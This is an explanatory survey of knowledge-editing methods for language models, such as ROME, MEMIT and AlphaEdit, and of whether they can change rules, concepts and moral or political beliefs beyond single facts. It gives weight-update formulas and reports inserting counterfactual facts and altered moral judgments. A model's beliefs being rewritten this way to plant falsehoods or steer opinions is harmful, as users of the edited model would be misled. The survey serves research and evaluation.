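# Whether methods for editing single facts in language models also work on broader beliefs

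## Single-fact editing and the beliefs that do not fit it

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about one chosen matter without retraining the whole model. Developers want it because facts go out of date, models learn errors in training, and retraining a large model is expensive. Most editing methods target only statements that link a subject to an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris." Many beliefs have a different form, such as mathematical rules, concepts, and views on taxation or on whether lying is ever permissible. It is much less clear whether the same methods can change those beliefs.

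### What an editor changes

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. By repeating this step it produces whole answers. Almost all current models are transformers, which work through a stack of layers. The model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. The list as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

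$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes one token's state at a time. The last token's state after the last layer yields the probabilities for the next word.

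Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes $a$ and $m$. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, so an editor that changes them changes the model's answers in every later conversation. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models used in many editing experiments, have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights.

A language model's knowledge is "only implicit", in the words of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Its weights are not labelled by fact, so nobody can look up an entry and correct it as they could in a conventional knowledge base, and its answers shift with the wording of the question. To work with this knowledge, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The subject and relation together make a prompt, "The Eiffel Tower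 is located in the city of", and the object is the word that should come next.

An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write as (s, r, o → o*) in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. If the new object is Rome, the editing method receives the prompt, the subject and the word "Rome", and must return a model that completes the prompt with "Rome" and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) does this by changing one weight matrix in one layer, and MEMIT spreads changes over several layers to insert many facts at once. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt or in a separate memory.

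Researchers often test edits with deliberately false statements. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 counterfactual statements, because earlier tests often asked for answers that the model already rated as likely. If a model starts giving an answer that it previously rated as improbable, the edit has had a real effect.

### The four standard scores

Researchers usually judge an edit by four scores. For the Eiffel Tower edit, the test prompts might look like this.

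| Score | How often the edited model... | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Rome |
| Paraphrase score | gives the new answer when the wording changes | "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is" | Rome |
| Locality | keeps answers that should not change | "The Louvre is located in the city of" | Paris |
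| Portability | answers correctly when the answer depends on the edited fact | "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" | Italy |

Papers use different names for these scores. Edit success is also called efficacy or reliability, the paraphrase score is also called generalization, and locality is also called specificity. Papers also calculate the scores differently, which matters more. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts an edit as reliable when the new object is the model's most probable answer. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues require only that the new object (Rome) be more probable than the original (Paris). This test is easier because a third answer may still be more probable than both, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

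The result of a locality test depends heavily on which other questions the tester picks. Meng and colleagues ask about subjects similar to the edited one for which the old object is still true, because questions on distant topics seldom reveal any damage. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, asking where the Louvre is tests locality better than asking for the boiling point of water.

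Yao and colleagues added a portability test because the rewordings in existing tests often changed only a few words. In their example, an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model should then answer Ann Arbor, not Dublin, when asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student. They also test whether the edit works when the subject is called by another name, and whether it works in reverse, from the object back to the subject.

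Papers draw the line between paraphrase and portability in different places. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts both rewordings and logically dependent questions as "generality", so a high generality score can mean quite different things in different papers. Some of this variation has gone since Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released *EasyEdit*, a toolkit that tests many editing methods with common versions of all four scores.

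### A short history

The early results concern models far smaller than those in use in 2026 and are now mainly of historical interest. Two groups published methods for modifying trained models in 2020. The next year, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined knowledge editing as a task and proposed measures for it. Its editor was a second neural network trained to predict the necessary change in the weights. In one example, it changed a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". Also in 2021, Dai, Dong and colleagues searched BERT, an early 12-layer model, for the individual units linked to each fact, and reported in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that they found about four per fact. Switching these units off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised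 it by 31%. They then made preliminary attempts to edit facts through these units. ROME and MEMIT followed in 2022.

Meng and colleagues noted that they had not investigated "logical, spatial, or numerical knowledge". A year later, Yao and colleagues still described personality, emotions, opinions and beliefs as "relatively uncharted territories" for editing. Most benchmarks for anything beyond single facts came later.

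### Belief as a working term

For the purposes of editing research, a belief is a stable disposition to assert a claim, draw inferences from it and act on it. This definition assumes nothing about consciousness and leaves open whether models have beliefs in some fuller sense. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional account, must be true and justified. "Belief" suits editing well because an edit can insert a false claim. Nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but a system could answer questions and plan journeys as if it were.

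Hase and colleagues treat the properties of belief, such as sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency, as matters of degree, so they test more than the edited sentence. A change to "A viper is a vertebrate" should carry over to "Vipers are vertebrates" and to the implied claim about whether a viper has a brain, but should not affect "A viper is venomous."

Some evidence also supports the part of the definition that concerns action. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to 16 prompts. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the inferred number ordered held-out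 responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but it did much worse for weaker models. The working definition therefore seems to describe something measurable, at least in strong models. However, none of those beliefs came from an edit, and many editing experiments use small models, whose responses the number probably predicts less well.

### Kinds of belief that are not single triples

*Knowledge Editing*, an overview of the field, divides knowledge other than structured facts into unstructured, common-sense and event-level knowledge. Grouping this knowledge by what happens when it is written as a subject-relation-object triple shows more directly where an editing method might have difficulty.

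Derived conclusions are the mildest case. In an example from *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024), an edit that names a new US president should also change the answer to "Who is the president's son?" This conclusion fits the triple format but needs two triples, (US, president, X) and (X, son, Y), and the edit supplies only the first.

The usual format for edits holds the relation fixed, but sometimes the relation is what needs to change. In 2021 Parag Agrawal went from chief technology officer of Twitter to chief executive, which changed the relation but not the subject or object. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) handles such edits by putting both the subject and the object in the prompt and making the relation the answer. For example, given "The relation between Lyon and Manila is", the model should answer "twin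 city".

Concepts fit the triple format even less well. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, represent a concept as a name and a definition, such as "publisher" and "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media". The only relation is an implied "is defined as", and the object is a phrase instead of a name. An edit also involves many subjects, because a new definition of "publisher" bears on Victoria University Press and every other publisher. Their benchmark has 452 concepts and 8,767 such instances. Powell and colleagues instead move one subject into a new category. "A cobra is a dog" fits the triple, but the cobra should now also bark and play fetch, so one subject acquires a whole set of new relations and objects.

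A rule has more than one object to edit. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) change the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b). The subject, "geometric mean", then needs three matching objects: the formula, a description in words ("the square root of the sum of the numbers") and a worked instance, √(16 + 9) = 5. Three is a minimum, because the rule has an instance for every pair of numbers.

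An evaluative belief is a belief that something is good, bad, better or worse, for example that higher taxes on the wealthy are a good thing. Written as a triple, it has a clear subject, but its relation is only "is" and its object is a verdict, which can be stronger or weaker in a way that "Paris" cannot. The triple has no place for the standard behind the verdict or the reasons for it. Such beliefs are easily confused with what Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, call factual opinions, which are the recorded stances of public figures in the form (figure, issue, opinion). "Donald Trump opposes higher taxes on the wealthy" is a claim about Trump, and a model can report it regardless of how it tends to answer questions about taxation itself. Factual opinions are simpler than evaluative beliefs, but they do not fully fit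 a triple either, because the issue takes the place of the relation and the opinion rests on evidence, such as speeches and votes, that the triple leaves out.

Normative beliefs are about what people ought to do or may do, for example that a person ought to confess a mistake. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) rewrites moral judgments as (action, verb, judgment). One of its edits changes what "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". The action fills the subject slot, and there is no separate slot for the person acting or the circumstances, though what someone ought to do usually depends on both. Also, saying that an act "demonstrates" something only describes or appraises the act, so a model could call confession self-incriminating and still advise people to confess.

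### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of whether such beliefs can be edited tend to conflate three questions. One is whether the belief can be put into the method's format. With some effort it usually can, as the moral triples show, so fitting the format is weak evidence that a belief can be edited. The choice of format also affects the result. Wei and colleagues point out that an edit to the object and an edit to the relation can express the same triple, yet they found that an edit made in one form had only a limited effect on questions in the other.

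Broader beliefs may be spread across more of a model than single facts are. ROME relies on evidence from causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the input and then restore one internal state at a time to see which one recovers the answer. For single facts, this evidence suggests that feed-forward networks in the middle layers matter most, as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. For relations, Wei and colleagues found that attention layers matter too. For rules, Wang and colleagues found two separate peaks in GPT-J, in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13 to 15 for numerical instances. If the traces show where knowledge is stored, which is open to doubt, a change to a single layer is unlikely to reach the whole rule.

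A successful edit may not change everything that depends on the edited fact. SERAC avoids the storage problem by keeping edits in a separate memory and leaving the original weights untouched. On GPT-J, Yao and colleagues measured 90% edit success for SERAC, but under 6% accuracy on questions one step away from the edited fact. ROME scored 99% on the edits and 51% on the one-step questions.

Those figures come from ordinary facts, where testers can say fairly exactly what should follow from an edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy but leave the Louvre in Paris. A view about what is permissible has no clear limit to its consequences, and reasonable people would disagree about what they are. One tester might therefore count a changed answer on a related moral question as a failure of locality, while another counts it as a success of portability.

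## How an editing method locates and rewrites one association

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods. Researchers look for the layers that seem to store a fact, then compute a change to the weights there. How they compute this change largely determines which inputs the edit affects, and so which beliefs it could change.

### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To do this, it computes a hidden state for every token at each of its 48 layers, and any of these states might carry the information that leads to "Seattle". To find out which ones do, Meng and colleagues run the model on the same prompt three times.

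1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenters record every hidden state and the probability of the right answer, $P(o)$.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The model loses most of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*(o)$.
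3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, the restored state carried something the model needed. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,\text{restored } h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

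The total effect, $P(o) - P_*(o)$, is how much the noise lowered the answer's probability. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the answer can be recovered.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Two places stood out. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Needle" in this case. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

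The experimenters also restored the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward networks (MLPs) separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring the output of any single layer made almost no difference. When they restored hidden states but froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, the states in the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that these states matter because later MLPs process them. Freezing attention instead did not remove the effect.

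From this evidence, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when a model recalls a fact, MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and attention in higher layers copies the needed information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact. ROME depends on that conjecture because it writes to only one layer, although the traces suggest that about ten are involved.

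On average, the last token of the subject is the decisive one, but there are exceptions even among simple facts. When the model names the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than "Player". When it states where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is mainly "Madame".

### The ROME write

Each MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the token's hidden state into a longer list of numbers, $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the MLP's output, $Wk$. ROME changes only $W$.

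Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store of keys and values. The list $k$ is a key that identifies the subject, and $Wk$ is the value, which is what the layer adds about that subject. All the pairs share the same weights, so changing the value for one key can alter the values for others.

An edit should make the new key $k$ produce a new value $v$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the old keys and values, the task is to find the matrix $W'$ that

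$$\text{minimises } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v.$$

The solution takes only a few lines. Assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$ (the superscript $T$ swaps rows and columns). The extra condition on $k$ adds one term, with an unknown list of numbers $L$:

$$W'KK^T = VK^T + Lk^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(W' - W)C = Lk^T$, and therefore

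$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^T.$$

Putting this into the condition $W'k = v$ gives

$$L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the layer currently gives. The term $C^{-1}k$ determines which other inputs the change affects. The update is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. This is called a rank-one matrix, hence the name "Rank-One Model Editing".

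Nobody can list all the keys a model learned in training, so $C$ has to be an estimate. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and used 100,000 of the resulting keys. The usual practice for MEMIT takes far more computation. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that it uses about 44 million tokens per edited layer, or 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J, but that less than 0.3% of those tokens gives nearly the same results. That so little text is enough shows how coarse the protection is. $C$ describes what keys look like on average in ordinary text and doesn't record particular facts that the edit should leave unchanged.

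The key $k$ comes from the subject alone. The method places short random texts before "Eiffel Tower", records the input to $W$ at the last token of the name, and averages these inputs so that the key does not depend on any single context.

To find $v$, the method freezes all weights and replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial list of numbers. It then adjusts these numbers step by step until the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a complete edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

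The relation therefore affects the edit only through $v$. In effect, the layer stores "located in Rome" under "Eiffel Tower", and a question about the tower's height or architect uses a very similar key and retrieves the same value. This is one plausible cause of subject overfitting, in which the edited model answers any question about the subject with the new object. The penalty in the search does not always prevent milder forms of this. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

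ROME still works well for isolated facts. On CounterFact, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in essentially all cases on the original prompt and in 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the correct object remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary finetuning of one layer matched ROME on the original prompts, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. Some edits also carried over to connected facts. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond.

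### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see how far an edit spreads. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The subject's key is $k = (1,0)$ and the new value is $v = (0,1)$.

Before the edit, $Wk = (1,0)$. The gap is $v - Wk = (-1,1)$, and the denominator $(C^{-1}k)^Tk$ is 1, so $L = (-1,1)$. The update is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

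| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), a partly similar key | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 60% |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

The same pattern holds in general. For any other key $q$, the output changes by

$$W'q - Wq = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^TC^{-1}q}{k^TC^{-1}k}.$$

The edit applies the same shift to every input, scaled by how closely the input's key resembles the edited key. The matrix $C$ gives less weight in this comparison to directions that are common in ordinary text. If the edited key is (1,1) and $C$ is the identity matrix, the keys (1,0) and (0,1) each receive half of the shift. If the first direction is more common in ordinary text, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, (1,0) receives 20% of the shift and (0,1) receives 80%.

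A 60% shift in one layer's output does not necessarily give the new answer a 60% probability, because later layers do not respond in proportion. An edit also affects only inputs whose keys resemble the edited key, and phrases with the same meaning can have different keys. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache. When the prompt said "tooth pain" instead, the model still recommended a dentist. A person who believed that lawyers treat toothache would give the same answer to both prompts.

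### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its side effects accumulate. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer," the paper that introduced MEMIT, tested 10,000 ROME edits in a row on GPT-J. Afterward, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edit prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%.

MEMIT inserts a whole batch at once. If $K_1$ holds the new keys, $V_1$ the new values and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the gaps, the change to a layer is

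$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is again an average over keys from ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that determines how strongly the method protects old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective and differ mainly in strictness. ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts a compromise between new and old pairs. In the worked example, with the identity matrix for $C_0$, MEMIT's formula moves the output for (1,0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

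MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the needed change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that after 10,000 edits, edit success was 96.7% and success on paraphrases was 89.7%, while accuracy on unrelated facts was almost unchanged at 26.6%.

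That test inserted all the facts together. In practice new edits arrive over months, and repeated MEMIT updates also damage a model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the compromise between new and old knowledge. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix $P$ then removes every other direction from the update. If $K_0$ holds the collected keys, $PK_0 = 0$, so that

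$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The layer's outputs for the protected keys stay the same however large the edit is. In the two-number example, if all ordinary keys point along (0,1), the direction (1,0) is free and AlphaEdit can use it. If some ordinary keys also point along (0.6, 0.8), no direction is free and the method cannot change anything. Real layers have many more directions, since a key in GPT-J has 16,384 numbers, but the number of free ones is still limited. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat those with very little use as free, which makes the guarantee approximate.

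Their comparison on Llama 3 (8 billion weights) used 2,000 CounterFact edits made in sequence:

| Llama 3 8B | Edit success | Paraphrase score | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Because CounterFact scores compare only two objects, a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT are not far above that. AlphaEdit scores much higher, but its locality still falls by more than 20 points, probably because similar subjects have similar keys.

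Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these probability scores for AlphaEdit on the original models and found similar edit success on Qwen2.5-3B. After about 5,000 edits, however, edit success fell to roughly 49% on all four models they tested at that length. On GPT-J it was back up to 98% by 10,000 edits, and they could not explain why. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even where the scores looked good, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was the cause.

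AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B in the same study. Phi-3 preferred the false object in 46% of cases even before editing, so the test may not have worked for that model. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the edit in a way the formula does not account for. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes single-fact MEMIT edits on the same model, so Gemma-2's design does not seem to rule out all locate-then-edit methods.

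AlphaEdit's protection suits an isolated fact better than a broad belief. If a model's view on taxation changed, many of its other answers should change too, but AlphaEdit might hold fixed the keys behind some of them.

### What the method presupposes

The formulas work for any $k$ and $v$, but the procedure for finding them assumes that the belief has a particular form.

The editing method needs a subject phrase because the key comes from the last token of the subject's name. In a fact about the Eiffel Tower, that phrase is "the Eiffel Tower", but for the belief that people should keep promises even when doing so disadvantages them, an editor could choose "people", "promises" or "keeping a promise". Each choice would make the edit apply to different inputs.

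One key also has to cover every question the belief affects. This is reasonable for a fact about the Eiffel Tower, since most questions about the tower name it. But a view on taxing the wealthy affects answers to questions about inheritance, public budgets and tax havens, many of which never contain the phrase used in the edit. Those questions produce other keys, so they may receive little or none of the shift.

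Finally, the target has to be short. The search for $v$ raises the probability of particular words after a particular prompt. "Rome" is an easy target because one word expresses the whole change. An argument or a rule needs several targets, and raising the probability of one does not necessarily raise the probability of the others.

MEMIT makes the same assumptions about each individual edit, but an editor can work around them by breaking a broad belief into hundreds of statements and inserting them together. Someone has to write out the belief's consequences in advance, and the model stores each one as a separate association. The update formula does not add implications that are missing from the list.

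### The reversal problem

An edit can fail even on a restatement of the same fact. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME's edits are "directional", meaning that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits.

This happens partly because most language models process text from left to right. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the model forms the subject's key before it reaches the relation. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, conclude that such models look up a fact through the subject and the text before it, and that no matching entry exists under the object. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location changes what the model retrieves when it reads "Eiffel Tower". If a user asks which famous tower stands in Rome, the prompt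 doesn't contain that name, and the key for "Rome" is closer to the unrelated key (0,1) in the worked example than to the key for "Eiffel Tower".

Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a sentence began with the city, it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada and Rome the capital of Italy. The researchers tested reversal only on relations like "capital of", which pair each country with one city. This restriction matters because many facts can't be reversed that way. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should not make the tower the answer to every question about Roman landmarks.

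Guo and colleagues report that published editors for left-to-right models raise accuracy on reverse questions by less than three percentage points. They compare these models with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. Even so, direct adaptations of the usual editors to diffusion models left reverse answers unchanged. Guo and colleagues' own editor also writes the reverse association, using versions of the sentence that hide the subject. It raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. This improvement comes from a second, automatically generated edit, so it is not evidence that the model infers one direction from the other.

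Meng and colleagues believe that left-to-right models store the two directions of a fact separately, even for true facts learned in training. If they are right, an edited fact that fails to reverse is no worse in this respect than one learned in training, so the failure is weaker evidence against the edit. Neither fact would then meet the working definition of belief, which requires a model to draw inferences from a claim.

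### Whether the traced layer is the right layer to edit

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at that location. Meng and colleagues found support for this when they averaged across facts. Edits carried over to paraphrases best in the middle layers, where the average traces were strong. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts.

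"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, it used causal tracing on the MLPs to measure how much of the lost probability each layer recovered. It then edited the fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

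The tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the standard choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, leaving little among the others for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with paraphrase and locality scores, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset and with another way of locating facts.

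They also changed the task in ways that might favor tracing. Instead of inserting a false fact, they erased the true one, strengthened it, or made the model produce it from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. That maximum came from the noisy-input task, which has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues base their explanation on how each layer adds to the hidden state. If layer 15 contributes "Paris", an edit at layer 6 can add enough of "Rome" to outweigh it. They think many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Tracing would then show where information passes through the model, while editing would show where an intervention can change the output. They still credit tracing with identifying the last subject token as a good place to edit.

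Later work has mostly supported them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further tests in which the choice of layer again predicted success better than tracing did, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, which makes it hard to see the traced layer as the place where the fact is stored.

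*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results. It compares how tracing effects and edit success vary across layers, and finds a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Like the averages of Meng and colleagues, this comparison is across layers, so even the high correlation does not show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

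Niu and colleagues accept the finding but reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding how a model works may not always help in changing it. They argue that the understanding was too narrow because it concentrated on the MLPs and neglected the rest of the process that produces an answer.

Successfully editing a broader belief at some layer is poor evidence that the belief was stored there. A failed edit is just as hard to interpret, because the problem may be the key or the target rather than the location.

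### Whether the layers store knowledge at all

Niu and colleagues go further and question what these methods rewrite. They call the "knowledge neuron thesis", the idea that MLP weights store facts like a key-value memory, "at best, an oversimplification".

Part of their argument comes from grammar. They applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons to the agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT they found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones, about as localised as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not used. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but does not require them. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar.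 Switching off such neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

ROME gave similar results. After an edit changed the verb following "the authors" from "are" to "is", the model made the same error in other sentences about the authors, but not in sentences about "the pilots". We would expect this from the worked example, because "pilots" has a different key. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which, and that these patterns are not knowledge.

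Their experiments show that a method for finding facts also finds grammar, and that ROME's edits fail under synonyms and reversal. So success on the edit prompt and its paraphrases cannot establish that a model has acquired a belief. But the experiments do not show that a model has no beliefs about the edited matter, since knowledge might consist of many patterns like the one ROME rewrites, together with the attention that connects them.

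Tests on newer models give some reason to look beyond the MLPs. Tracing still finds concentrated effects in many of them, but in different places. *Moir* (2026) reports a peak at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and in OLMo2 the effect was spread more broadly. An editing method therefore cannot assume that the same layer will work in another model, or even in the assistant version of the same base model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) departs further from the original account, finding that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs at the last subject token.

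Editing attention instead is difficult. When Meng and colleagues tried this to relocate the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model repeated the new location when given the original prompt, but called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which studied a model of only 124 million weights, offers a reason. Attention adds a mixture of information from other tokens to each token, so an association written there cannot be confined to one subject. That would seriously hinder editing any belief that depends mainly on how a model combines the parts of a sentence.

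## Whether an edit reaches conclusions several steps away

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. This requires combining the edited fact with the unedited fact that Rome is in Italy. Derived conclusions like this should be the easiest of the broader beliefs to change, because each step is still a subject-relation-object triple. If editing methods fail here, there is little reason to expect them to work on rules or moral views.

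### The multi-hop test

Suppose an edit changes (s, r₁, o) to (s, r₁, o*), and the model already knows a second fact, (o*, r₂, o₂*). The tester asks a question that names s and both relations but not o*, and accepts only o₂* as the answer. Researchers call each fact in the chain a hop and call o*, which links the two facts, the bridge entity. An edit can also change the second fact, in which case the question doesn't name the edited subject.

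Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a benchmark of such questions, from Wikidata, a public database of triples. They collected chains of two to four facts, kept those in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and replaced one or more facts with false ones. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. If a user then asks which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is based in, the model should answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, the home of Pixar.

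The table gives results for GPT-J on 3,000 of these questions. The first row is for the original answers. For the last column, the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

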